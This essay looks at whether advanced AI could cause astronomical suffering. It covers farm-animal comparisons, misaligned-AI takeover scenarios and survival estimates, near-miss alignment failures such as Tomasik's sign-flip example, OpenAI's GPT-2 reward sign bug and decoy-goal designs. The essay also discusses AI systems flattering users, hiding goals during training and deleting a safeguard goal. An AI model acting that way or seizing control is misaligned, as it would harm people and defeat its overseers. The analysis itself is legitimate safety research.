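Farms kill more than three times as many of these insects as fish, but they hold almost six times as many fish as insects at any one time. All these figures are rough, and Rethink Priorities' range for the insects killed runs from 51 billion to 2.6 trillion. Its central forecast is that farms will kill almost six trillion animals from these groups in 2033, most of them insects. How much suffering that would add depends on how intensely the animals suffer, and insects might suffer very little or not at all.

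Farm conditions also affect how intense the suffering is. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates from limited data that about 74% of farmed land animals, or some 23 billion at any time, live on factory farms. With fish included, the share is 94%. There is no single definition of a factory farm. In the United States, where the data are better and the share is about 99%, the official criteria include confining large numbers of animals for at least 45 days a year, and a medium-sized chicken operation can hold more than 100,000 birds. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* describes calves taken from their mothers shortly after birth and piglets castrated without anaesthetic.

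Technical progress has also given us ways to reduce suffering, such as anaesthetics, vaccines and substitutes for meat. DiGiovanni points to long-term improvements in human health and life satisfaction, and to meat grown from cells, which might eventually end the demand for farmed animals. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people buy factory-farmed meat because it is cheap, and would buy something else if it were cheaper, just as machines have reduced the demand for slaves. Farming has also replaced much wild habitat, where many animals starve or die of disease. So although we can be fairly confident that the suffering of farmed animals has grown enormously, we can be much less confident that the total for all animals has grown.

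However, inventing a way to prevent pain doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. Surgeons have had effective anaesthetics since the 1840s, but many farmers still castrate piglets without them because pain relief takes time and money. People have sometimes withheld it from other people too. Sotala and Gloor mention opponents of anaesthesia for childbirth in Victorian London who worried more that it might cause "improper" dreams than about the pain. Cell-grown meat could end factory farming if it became cheap and people liked it, but the number of animals killed is still rising. Better technology let farmers cause either more suffering or less, and costs and customers largely decided which they did.

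### Suffering as a by-product

An advanced AI might cause suffering in much the same way, as a side effect of large projects. To run a factory or settle another planet, it might build huge numbers of smaller agents, such as worker robots or programs that each handle one task. Sotala and Gloor argue that some of these agents might suffer. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, as when a burnt animal learns to avoid fire. If something like pain were also the most efficient way to control a robot, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason not to use it. Writers on the subject use the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger system that suffer.

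Those workers might also be happy some of the time, but Sotala and Gloor suggest a reason they might not be. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear prompts escape, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build an individual's own skills and resources. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have much more use for fear than for joy. Fredrickson's theory is about human emotions, though, and applying it this way is a big stretch. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, expects digital copies of human minds to spend most of their time working and still be generally happy.

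Sotala and Gloor point out that even an AI that cared about suffering might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design robots that don't. It might do this if it accepted Bostrom's argument that every second of delay prevents an enormous number of happy lives.

Simulations are another possible source of suffering. By Bostrom's figures, the computers around one star could simulate more than a quadrillion copies of today's human population at once. An AI might simulate people to study their psychology, or simulate evolution to learn how often intelligent life appears. DiGiovanni argues that detailed simulations would improve forecasts and so help with complex plans, which would give many kinds of civilisation a reason to run them. The inhabitants of a detailed enough simulation might be conscious, and a simulation of evolution could include many generations of animals dying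 of hunger, disease and predators. Removing the pain would take effort and might make the results less accurate.

Spreading wildlife to other planets could cause suffering even without digital minds. People or AI systems might make a planet habitable and stock it with animals, or send out simple organisms and leave them to evolve. DiGiovanni argues that each planet would, on average, repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. There may be little practical reason to do this, but someone who values untouched nature for its own sake might think it worthwhile.

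An AI that gave suffering no weight would accept any amount of it for the smallest gain, so one useful activity could be enough to cause suffering on a vast scale. If there were twenty such activities, each with an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. But the real chances aren't independent, because most of the proposed activities require digital minds that can suffer. If such minds are impossible, all of those activities are ruled out.

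The main reply is that an efficient system may have no use for suffering. As far as anyone can tell, warehouse robots avoid walls without feeling pain. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would always be happy but less so when something went wrong. A more capable designer should be better at finding alternatives like this. It might also forecast with simple statistical models instead of using more computing power than necessary to simulate conscious beings. DiGiovanni accepts that digital labour is unlikely to cause an s-risk by default if minds that barely suffer are very easy to build.

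I think the reply works best for workers, because whoever builds them wants their work, not their pain. But the painless design can't require many more resources than the painful one, unless the builder cares enough to provide them. The reply is weaker for simulations, where pain may be part of what the AI wants to study. It hardly applies to wildlife, since animals on a new planet would suffer without anyone designing them to.

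### The ceiling on happiness

Any technology that let a star support 10²⁵ miserable minds could also let it support 10²⁵ happy ones, and Bostrom had the happy ones in mind. He thought a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would probably also be able to make life there worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that a civilisation with this ability might not use it. They note that the world wasted a third of its food while an estimated 795 million people went hungry.

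Sotala and Gloor summarise a more hopeful argument from Carl Shulman. If systems designed purely for pleasure or purely for suffering can produce equal amounts of each per unit of energy, even a slight tendency towards kindness among those who control the energy could make total happiness larger than total suffering. The argument would fail if a single ruler without compassion prevented anyone from creating that happiness. Somebody might also create suffering on purpose, for instance as a threat.

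A small calculation shows what happens if the two ceilings rise together. Suppose the future has a 90% chance of containing 10 units of happiness and a 10% chance of containing 10 units of suffering. Its expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

If technology makes both outcomes a thousand times larger and leaves their chances unchanged, the expected value rises from 8 to 8,000. If the chances were reversed, it would fall from −8 to −8,000. Raising both ceilings equally magnifies the expected value without changing its sign, so a higher ceiling on suffering doesn't necessarily make the future worse in expectation.

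If a suffering-focused view gives suffering a weight of k, the expected value in the first case is 9 − k, which is negative for any k above 9. Expected suffering rises from 1 unit to 1,000, which is enough for a negative utilitarian to judge the change as worse.

The ceilings may also rise by different amounts. Sotala and Gloor cite psychological research suggesting that bad experiences affect people more strongly than good ones, and that their effects fade more slowly. This asymmetry could be specific to evolved animals, in which case a designer of new minds could remove it. If it holds for minds in general, the worst possible lives might be more intense than the best. With the chances in the example, the worst lives would have to be more than nine times as intense as the best for the expected value to be negative.

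## Would a powerful AI with unintended goals cause suffering, or only death?

An AI able to run 10²⁵ minds around a star might have no reason to run any. Suppose its makers fail to give it the goals they intended, and it ends up with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would take the metal, the farmland and eventually the sunlight that people need. Everyone would die, but the AI would gain nothing by making them suffer first.

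Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI would cause extinction in pursuit of almost any goal, but would cause something worse only if it had a very unusual one. Achieving a simple goal usually involves rearranging matter, and people die because the AI can use the atoms in their bodies or because they are in the way. To cause a fate worse than death, an AI would have to aim for a particular terrible state of the world, as the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* does when it keeps the last five humans alive to torture them. Such states are a tiny fraction of what an AI might aim for.

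*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI that was completely indifferent to people would still kill them. Living things contain energy that it could burn. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another that could become its rival, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever. None of this gives the AI a reason to keep people alive in pain.

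We can get a rough idea of how small the target is from the length of the shortest description of a goal. One standard approach halves a goal's probability for every extra binary digit, or bit, in that description. Suppose a goal that involves conscious human minds takes 200 more bits to describe than one that doesn't. That is only about as much information as 25 typed letters, so the true figure could be much higher. The probability of such a goal is then about

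2⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶¹

Bostrom has estimated that the far future could hold 10⁵⁸ centuries of simulated human life. Even if such a goal made all of them miserable, multiplying by its 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ chance of arising gives an expected 0.006 centuries of misery, or about seven months of one person's life. If AI goals were random, the chance of a terrible goal could be so small that the expected suffering would be small too, even with astronomical stakes.

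### Goals that come from training

But training shapes an AI's goals, so they aren't random. Developers train their systems on text that people wrote, and then reward the answers that people like. When today's systems go wrong, they usually pursue something close to what their developers rewarded, such as flattering users instead of helping them. A far more capable system with a flaw of this kind could easily have a goal that involves people. The 200-bit estimate would no longer apply, because a system trained on human writing already has concepts of people and pain, and would need very little extra information to have a goal about them.

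A goal can involve people without giving the AI any reason to hurt them, though training might also pass on some of our worse motives, such as a taste for revenge or for power over others. Christiano, who has argued for years that AI might care about us slightly, thinks training encourages spite much less than evolution did. If AI systems do learn to make threats, he expects that they will mostly use them as a tool and won't come to enjoy them. Training could still reward spite if developers make many AI systems compete with one another, and trying to teach a sense of justice could produce an AI that wants wrongdoers to suffer. Experiments on current models provide some evidence about malice, but Yudkowsky's argument could fail even if no AI ever became malicious.

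An AI that doesn't want suffering can still cause it while pursuing another goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser might run painful simulations to improve its forecasts. Other people's aims could also lead to suffering. Developers are trying to give AI human values, and if they almost succeed, its goals could end up closer to some terrible ones. A rival could try to influence an AI that cared about people by threatening to torture them.

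An AI with many separate goals is also more likely to have at least one that requires people to suffer. If it has a thousand goals, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of requiring this, the chance that at least one does is about one in a thousand. Having more goals also raises the chance that at least one involves treating people kindly.

### Would slight concern for people be enough?

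An AI would only have to care about people a little to let them live. In a reply to Soares, Christiano estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, probably by about a month, because it would have to expand its industry more carefully to keep the Earth habitable. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on protecting the environment, and even on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

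Christiano cites humans as evidence that AI might have this much concern. We are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and we spend more than a millionth of our resources on weaker creatures that can do nothing for us. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to behave kindly. Those systems could still end up caring nothing for us, but Christiano sees no good reason to be 90% sure that they will.

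Soares replied that caring about people can mean many things. Soares might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but would rather spend the money helping them develop until they understood friendship, whether or not they had asked for that. An AI might likewise prefer an "improved" version of humanity to existing people.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes how an AI that cared a little about people could still harm them. Suppose an AI wants free people to get what they want and gives them a small share of the universe. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for it. It might satisfy people's desire for revenge as well as love. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a simulated world and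 leave them alone there, and the first people to master that world could rule the others until the stars went out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, and they doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference. They add that an AI that did absorb every idea it read about would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven.

Christiano finds this an odd picture of kindness, because people who want to help another creature usually notice if it hates what they are doing and try something else. They don't need a complete theory of its deepest wishes to see that it would rather not die. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly toward Christiano's view and accepted that there might be at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and "warp" them in some way it preferred.

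Christiano has the better argument about survival, since it is hard to be confident that a complicated mind wouldn't devote even a billionth of its resources to keeping people alive. But we can infer much less from it about how the survivors would live. If training could leave an AI with a trace of kindness, it could presumably also leave a trace of some other human motive. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want.

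### How many people would survive?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

In the notes, AI systems have about an 85% chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep people alive. There is then about a 20% chance that slight motivation isn't enough. An AI in a great hurry might refuse to wait even a month. Several AI systems might be locked in an industrial race that none could afford to slow down for. Or an AI might mean to save people and never get round to it, as human organisations often fail to do small, cheap things outside their main business. Multiplying the chances gives

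0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that slight motivation exists and is enough. Greenblatt also allows for an AI that cares about people a good deal, and for one that doesn't want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, the chance of extinction from industrial growth is about 15%. The rest of the 25% comes from AI systems that want people dead, or do something to them that amounts to killing them (4%), and from the fighting and killing involved in taking power (about 5%).

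These are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the notes as "pretty low-effort". One reader replied that the chance of AI caring even a little was no more than 10 to 15%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back if industrial growth began to kill them. He thinks they would die passively only if AI disempowered everyone almost at once.

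Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI alters them without their consent in a way they would consider as bad as death, or worse. Some of the "deaths" could therefore be fates worse than death, and according to the notes, some of the survivors could face such fates too. The numbers above therefore don't imply a 75% chance that humanity avoids anything worse than extinction.

Many survivors might have lives that were neither wonderful nor terrible. *Levels of Doom*, an essay on the language of AI risk, distinguishes extinction from disempowerment, in which people survive but AI permanently limits what they can become. Suppose everyone lived happily on a billionth of the available resources, and the AI used the rest for something worthless. If value rises in proportion to resources, the takeover would destroy 99.9999999% of the future's value. That is an existential catastrophe by Greaves's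 measure, but it is slightly better than extinction, and the survivors would probably consider it far better.

### People as trading goods, curiosities and test subjects

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive in exchange for something it wanted. Greenblatt suggests that it might one day meet aliens who valued human survival. It might also make a kind of bargain with a distant civilisation it would never contact, if each side could predict what the other would do. A trading partner that cared about people would probably want them to have good lives.

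But buyers might have other reasons. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the book's supplement, describes an AI that kills everyone but records how their brains were arranged, then meets aliens in deep space who want a copy. The aliens run the digital humans in a sort of zoo, for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible way they know for humanity to go on living after such an AI, and they don't consider it a happy one. How well the digital humans lived would depend on how the aliens treated them.

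An AI might also preserve people as a record of its own history. If it only stored their brains in amber or their data in a file, they would feel nothing, so this would be much the same as death. The outcome could become worse than death if the AI later used what it had stored to run simulations of these people, because the simulations could suffer.

Elon Musk's company xAI has said it will build AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, on the theory that such an AI would find people interesting and therefore keep them safe. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of an AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could make more symmetrical objects from the same atoms. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Egg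 producers did something similar with chickens, and they considered the birds' comfort only when someone with influence cared about it. An AI that valued people for what they could supply would have just as little reason to make them comfortable.

People probably wouldn't be useful enough for an AI to treat them well once robots could do physical work. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of the supplement, points out that a human working with a chess program now plays worse than the program alone. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to have better sources of advice than people, since it could design a wide variety of other minds.

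People might be more useful to an AI as test subjects. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence running simulations of conscious human minds would discard them once they stopped yielding useful information. The AI would cause only as much suffering as its research required, and it would usually have other uses for the computing power. But an AI with very modest goals might have fewer other uses for it. An AI whose only goal was to protect a single paperclip, for example, could spend most of its resources studying possible threats.

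The test subjects might not be anyone alive today. There are so many possible human minds that an AI simulating typical ones would almost never reproduce a particular person by chance. It would need a reason to copy a specific person, such as predicting how a president or one of its own developers would respond to a takeover.

Of these reasons for keeping people, curiosity may be the most dangerous to them, because it gives an AI a use for human minds but no concern for how they feel. Kindness is much safer, but Yudkowsky and Soares's examples show that it can also go wrong.

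### How likely is extreme suffering for people alive today?

Most writing about s-risks is about minds that don't exist yet. An analysis on LessWrong focuses instead on the people who would be alive when a superintelligence took over, and on simulations of their minds. Its author hopes this topic will matter to readers who care more about their families than about the distant future.

The analysis gives three reasons to think that extreme suffering for these people is much less likely than death. Only a tiny share of possible goals involve humans at all. Filling the universe with paperclips is simpler than keeping people alive or copying their brains. And most people who work on AI safety worry mainly about extinction, which suggests that they consider it more likely.

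But the author lists several things that could raise the risk. A misaligned AI's goals might still be related to the human tasks and data used in its training. It might run painful simulations for practical reasons, or learn spite from human examples. Developers might nearly align an AI but fail in a way that is worse than not trying, or they might succeed and a cruel person might misuse it. The author thinks these could make suffering more likely than chance alone would suggest, but doesn't settle on a probability.

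One reader objected that we shouldn't start by assuming all goals are equally likely, since developers will certainly try to give AI goals that involve people. The author agreed that they would try, but asked whether a failed attempt would produce conscious humans or only "molecular smiley faces". An AI that learned to value smiles could fill the universe with tiny pictures of them and no longer need human faces.

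It is reasonable not to choose a number here, because the answer depends almost entirely on how AI systems come to have their goals. Suppose you are 99% sure that their goals are effectively random and that the chance of extreme suffering is therefore 10⁻⁶⁰. You give the remaining 1% to a theory on which training sometimes produces cruel goals, and the chance is one in a thousand. Your overall estimate should be

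0.99 × 10⁻⁶⁰ + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the theory you think is probably wrong. Someone who gave that theory a 50% chance would have an estimate fifty times higher. Yudkowsky's argument can therefore make extreme suffering look unlikely, but it can't justify a figure like 10⁻⁶⁰ unless we are almost certain that training has no tendency to produce such goals.

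Even a fairly high estimate wouldn't show that misaligned AI is the main source of s-risk. Christiano doubts that it accounts for most s-risk, and isn't sure the risk would be higher with a misaligned AI than without one.

### What greater capability would change

Greenblatt expects a takeover by less powerful AI systems to kill a larger share of humanity, because they would find it harder to secure power without killing people. They might release a disease to weaken their opponents, or kill most people afterwards to prevent a rebellion. A far more capable AI could leave everyone alive and still keep power. According to one reply to Soares, it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using only a tiny share of its resources.

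Once AI is able to take over, further gains in capability could make extinction less likely if the AI cares about people at least slightly. An AI with no such concern would still kill people for the resources, unless someone offered it something in return for sparing them. What happened to any people it spared would depend more on exactly what the AI wanted from them.

Greater capability would also make it easier to alter people's bodies and minds. Farmers with only a partial understanding of biology have bred chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. An AI that could freely edit genes and brains could change people much further and faster. But if it valued people only for something they produced, it might eventually replace them, just as it would replace human workers once it had good enough robots.

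An AI that liked having humans for their own sake could keep them long after they stopped being useful. The United States still has about a quarter as many horses as it had around 1920, although cars and tractors have taken over nearly all of their work, and people keep many of them because they enjoy having horses. As the AI became more capable, it would also have more power to change humans to suit its preferences.

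A more capable AI would also be better at achieving its exact goals, which might be only loosely related to the ones we intended. For example, if its goal were to be praised by people, helping them might be the easiest way to earn praise while it was weak. Once it was powerful, it could force people to praise it, or replace them with simulations that praised it constantly. Crude simulations would feel nothing, so replacing people with them would cause extinction without lasting suffering. If the goal required praise from real people, they might spend their lives in a state they hated. Or the AI might alter their brains so that they were sincerely delighted, which some people would consider worse than death and others wouldn't.

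The lack of even one human value in an AI could matter more at this level of control. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that shares every human value except a liking for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and makes everyone repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, since anyone able to give an AI all the other values could probably add the last one. A weaker AI with the same flaw would produce a slightly dull world, which people could still change.

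Finally, greater capability makes small preferences matter more. Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of its resources to a human-related goal that happens to require misery. The Earth supports about eight billion people, so if the AI controlled only the Earth, that share would support eight. If it controlled the Virgo Supercluster and could run the 10³⁸ minds in Bostrom's estimate, the same share would support 10²⁹. The effect of an equally small preference for happy people would grow by the same factor.

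## Can almost succeeding at alignment be worse than failing?

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik worries that an attempt at alignment could fall just short of success and do enormous harm because it came so close. He calls this a "near miss". A paperclip maximiser doesn't value minds, so it might leave very few of them. An AI with almost exactly the values its makers intended would probably fill its part of the universe with minds, and one mistake in how it treated them could affect them all.

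Tomasik calls his simplest example SignFlip. Suppose programmers have written down everything people value as a function V, which gives every possible future a score. They tell a powerful AI to make V as large as possible. Then a cosmic ray hits a memory chip and changes a plus to a minus, so the AI maximises −V. It now looks for the future with the lowest score, which is the worst one possible according to those values.

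He hopes this example is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and separate teams could each write the function and compare results. But people do make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, hackers sent a fake Google security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, and Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email". Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either a correct reply or complete gibberish would have kept the hackers out.

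In Tomasik's other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill space with as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It builds slightly abnormal brains, and the creatures have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer much less than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering. But there could be a vast number of these minds, and none of them would exist if people hadn't wanted to create happy ones.

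Kindness to animals has already gone wrong in a similar way. Some Buddhists buy captive birds to free them, and Tomasik quotes an account of groups ordering birds in bulk from retailers while hunters wait to recapture them after the release. This trapping happens only because people care about the birds.

### Why a more accurate goal can make things worse

In SignFlip, the outcome gets worse as the programmers describe human values more precisely. Suppose they tell the AI only to maximise the number of happy people. With the sign reversed, the AI minimises that number, which it can do by killing everyone, an outcome no worse than extinction. If they instead use happiness minus suffering, H − S, a universe full of people in agony scores far below an empty one, which scores zero, so the reversed AI has a reason to create people in agony. If the programmers also persuade everyone that insects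 matter, the AI has a reason to create tormented insects too.

Tomasik concludes that the safest moral theory to give an AI depends on how alignment goes wrong. In SignFlip, the safest would be a theory that counts only happiness, because its lowest-scoring universe is an empty one. Negative utilitarianism would be as dangerous as classical utilitarianism, since the lowest-scoring universe under either contains as much suffering as possible. In MisconfiguredMinds, however, negative utilitarianism would be safest, because an AI that cared only about preventing suffering wouldn't try to fill space with happy minds.

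Wider moral concern could also increase the suffering in MisconfiguredMinds. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's has about 3 billion, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed to simulate one person. If people taught it to value a cow more than 1/28 as much as a person, it could create more of what it valued by simulating cows. Any defect in the cows' minds would then cause more total suffering, at least according to people who value cows that highly. The same applies to digital minds if they take fewer resources to create than biological ones.

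### The hump in the curve

These examples suggest that alignment research could increase one kind of danger before reducing it. With no research, Tomasik expects something like a paperclip maximiser, and the risk of a near miss is close to zero. The risk is also zero if the research is perfect, because the AI then has exactly the right values. The risk peaks somewhere in between. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, in which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes from 0% to 100%.

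A simple model produces the same shape. Let *a* be the chance that an AI has goals about minds like ours, *b* the chance that it gets the details right if it does, and *c* the share of the remaining mistakes that cause suffering on a vast scale. Then

near-miss risk = a × (1 − b) × c

Suppose that *c* is always 1%, and that research raises *a* and *b* together. The risk is 0.09% when both are 10%, 0.25% when both are 50%, and 0.09% again when both are 90%. More research therefore increases the risk until both reach 50%, then reduces it.

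The curve covers only near misses. An AI that ignored human values could still cause suffering, and so could one that shared them, since people aren't always kind. The curve also leaves out the happiness that a successful attempt could create. Tomasik thinks that someone worried about near misses would do better to study how to prevent them than to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole.

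Tomasik also isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that built slightly defective minds might still have learned that nobody should be tortured or eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would be willing to simulate these things if that helped it plan. Some near-miss AIs might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that they created much less of it than people would have. But he thinks SignFlip and more realistic errors like it could be so terrible that, even if these errors are very unlikely, they make near misses especially dangerous.

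### One chance in a million

How unlikely would a flipped sign have to be before it was safe to give an AI the goal of minimising suffering? Tomasik suggests a rough calculation. Call the greatest amount of suffering that anyone could physically create 1 unit. He guesses that the future will by default contain about a millionth of that, or 10⁻⁶ units. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's sign flips. If the goal works as intended, the AI prevents all suffering at best, and if the sign flips, it creates the full unit. Expected suffering with the AI is then

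(1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p

This is more than the default amount whenever *p* is greater than one in a million. There is far less suffering to remove than an AI could add.

The one-in-a-million figure comes from the guess about the default. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of the maximum, the goal would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a flip was below one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes nobody could stop the reversed AI before it reached the physical limit.

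Most importantly, it counts only suffering. Suppose the AI aims for happiness minus suffering, success would create 1 unit of happiness, and a flip would create 1 unit of suffering. The expected value is then (1 − p) − p, which is positive for any *p* below 50%. If suffering has a weight of *k*, the project is worthwhile when

p < 1 / (1 + k)

With a *k* of 10, that means any chance of a flip below about 9%. So the argument is alarming mainly for people who give happiness little or no weight. Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that people should stop caring about suffering. He thinks this concern probably does a lot of good among people who study these problems, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI's goals.

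### OpenAI's sign error

A sign error of this kind has already occurred in the training of a language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an OpenAI project whose authors included Christiano. The team wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People repeatedly chose the best of four possible continuations, and the team used about 5,000 of these choices to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a piece of text. They then trained GPT-2 to maximise

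R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training writes that continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would have written it. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the reward when the model drifts too far from ordinary English, and β sets the size of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the whole reward formula. That would normally produce nonsense, because it also rewards the model for moving away from ordinary English. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty a second time, so the penalty still kept the text close to ordinary English. In effect, GPT-2 learned to maximise −r − β log(π / ρ), which meant writing fluent text that people would hate.

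The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, as Toyota's "Andon cord" lets workers stop a production line.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a public summary of the work, called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was maximally bad only by the standards of people rating short pieces of fiction. But the incident shows that a reversed goal can produce competent behaviour. It also supports Tomasik's point about precision, because the team's instruction about what to rate lowest determined what the faulty model wrote.

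It is much weaker evidence about whether such a bug could cause a catastrophe. In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one commenter considered an AI that starts out knowing nothing and trains on the opposite of its intended objective, and gave less than a one-in-a-million chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The commenter had made this mistake many times and so expected the AI to learn nothing. Another participant first estimated roughly 1 in 3,000, then lowered it to about 1 in 30,000 because developers would turn such a system off. Someone who put the chance at about one in a million still took it seriously, because a major AI company had already made the error.

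The first commenter worried more about a different design, in which developers build a very capable system and then "slot in" a goal that it takes literally, but doubted that anyone would build AI this way. Language models fall in between. GPT-2 could already write fluent English when the faulty reward was applied, and later models know far more by the time developers start shaping their behaviour with rewards. However, that shaping is still gradual, and anyone who read GPT-2's output during the night would have seen the problem. The commenter also thought a reversed AI couldn't hide its goal during training, because learning to deceive takes time. This is less reassuring if the AI learned to deceive before the faulty reward was applied.

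Researchers have since reversed labels on purpose, training reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful answer was marked as better (*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, 2026). The reward models came to prefer harmful answers far more often than language models trained on the same pairs did. This matters because a reward model's scores can shape everything that a language model later learns. A developer could easily detect a complete reversal by testing the reward model on a few obvious cases, but a reversal limited to some rare topics would be harder to find.

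### Would better aim help?

Whether alignment research makes near misses more likely depends on which side of the peak we are on. Michael St. Jules (2021) raised a version of this problem in an online discussion, asking why anyone should expect AI safety work to prevent more astronomical suffering than it causes. He pointed out that most safety work makes extinction less likely, and that an AI that killed everyone might leave no suffering behind. Preventing that extinction could therefore increase the risk of astronomical suffering.

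Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who noted that he had a conflict of interest, replied by comparing alignment to darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, and it scores very highly. Some other parts of the board score far below zero, because a goal that vaguely resembles the intended one could involve minds that suffer. Missing the board scores zero and represents an AI like a paperclip maximiser, which has no interest in creating minds. If we were going to miss the board anyway, slightly better aim could be harmful.

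But Byrnes expects ordinary developers to hit the board without any help from safety researchers. They all want their AI to do what they ask, and the obvious techniques are good enough to give it a goal related to the intended one, but not to get the goal right. Better aim should then move the dart towards the bullseye. In the simple model, *a* is already close to 1. If it is 95% and *c* is 1%, raising *b* from 10% to 50% reduces the risk from about 0.9% to 0.5%.

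St. Jules wasn't convinced. If safety work could increase suffering when AI goals were far from human ones, he saw no clear reason why it couldn't also do so when they were close. An AI that shared more of our values might be more interested in creating conscious beings and might come into conflict with others over them. In the model, *c* could then rise as alignment improves. If it rose from 1% to 3% while *b* rose from 10% to 50%, the risk would increase from about 0.9% to 1.4%.

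Byrnes has the stronger case about our starting point, since developers already train AI on human writing and reward it for pleasing people. He added that his claim depended on the type of AI he studies, and that other designs might produce an AI with a hidden, arbitrary goal, such as making its whole field of view white. But starting near the right goal doesn't guarantee that the risk keeps falling as we get closer to it. A sign flip is most dangerous when everything else about the goal is correct, so some of the worst outcomes could come from goals that are almost right.

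Byrnes accepted that an AI with a full set of human values would bring special dangers, including sign errors and threats from other AIs. He argued that safety research should therefore ask whether anyone ought to build such an AI, since AI systems for limited tasks might be better. St. Jules replied that research on whether to build it is hard to separate from research on how to build it, because work on how AI could learn human values may help someone attempt it later, whatever safety researchers recommend.

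The two also disagreed about how to act under such deep uncertainty. Byrnes imagined two equally skilled teams about to play an unfamiliar board game. One spends an hour studying the rules, and the other throws them away and watches television. Neither gets feedback before the game, but Byrnes would bet on the team that studied. St. Jules thought the possible benefits and harms of AI safety work were often too evenly matched for that comparison to apply. They agreed that some research is almost certainly helpful and that some could backfire. Byrnes put most technical work in the helpful group, while St. Jules was unsure about nearly all of it.

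### Keeping away from the worst designs

Another participant in the discussion pointed to a possible remedy in Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which proposes that an AI's design should be very different from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI that maximises V fails this test, because changing a single sign makes it maximise −V. It also fails if other agents can blackmail it, because they can work out from V exactly which threat would be most effective.

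Yudkowsky argues that fates worse than death are a much narrower target than extinction. If that's right, it may be possible to stay well away from them. He doesn't think we can keep the same distance from extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is probably close to one that could destroy it. We accept this kind of closeness in other technology. For example, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very similar to one that gives −34, and engineers try to prevent the error.

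One apparent solution is to give the AI a decoy. Its goal becomes

U = V + W

where W says that the worst thing in the universe is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. A blackmailer would threaten to print the code instead of threatening to torture people.

Yudkowsky thinks a capable AI would remove the decoy. It would realise that the only reason anyone had to print the code was that its own goals forbade it, so the best way to prevent the paper from existing would be to leave W out of the next version of itself. A revised decoy could use some event that people don't care about but that is bound to happen at least once, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. The AI would also have to limit its effort to prevent this event to a small amount, or it would neglect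 everything else.

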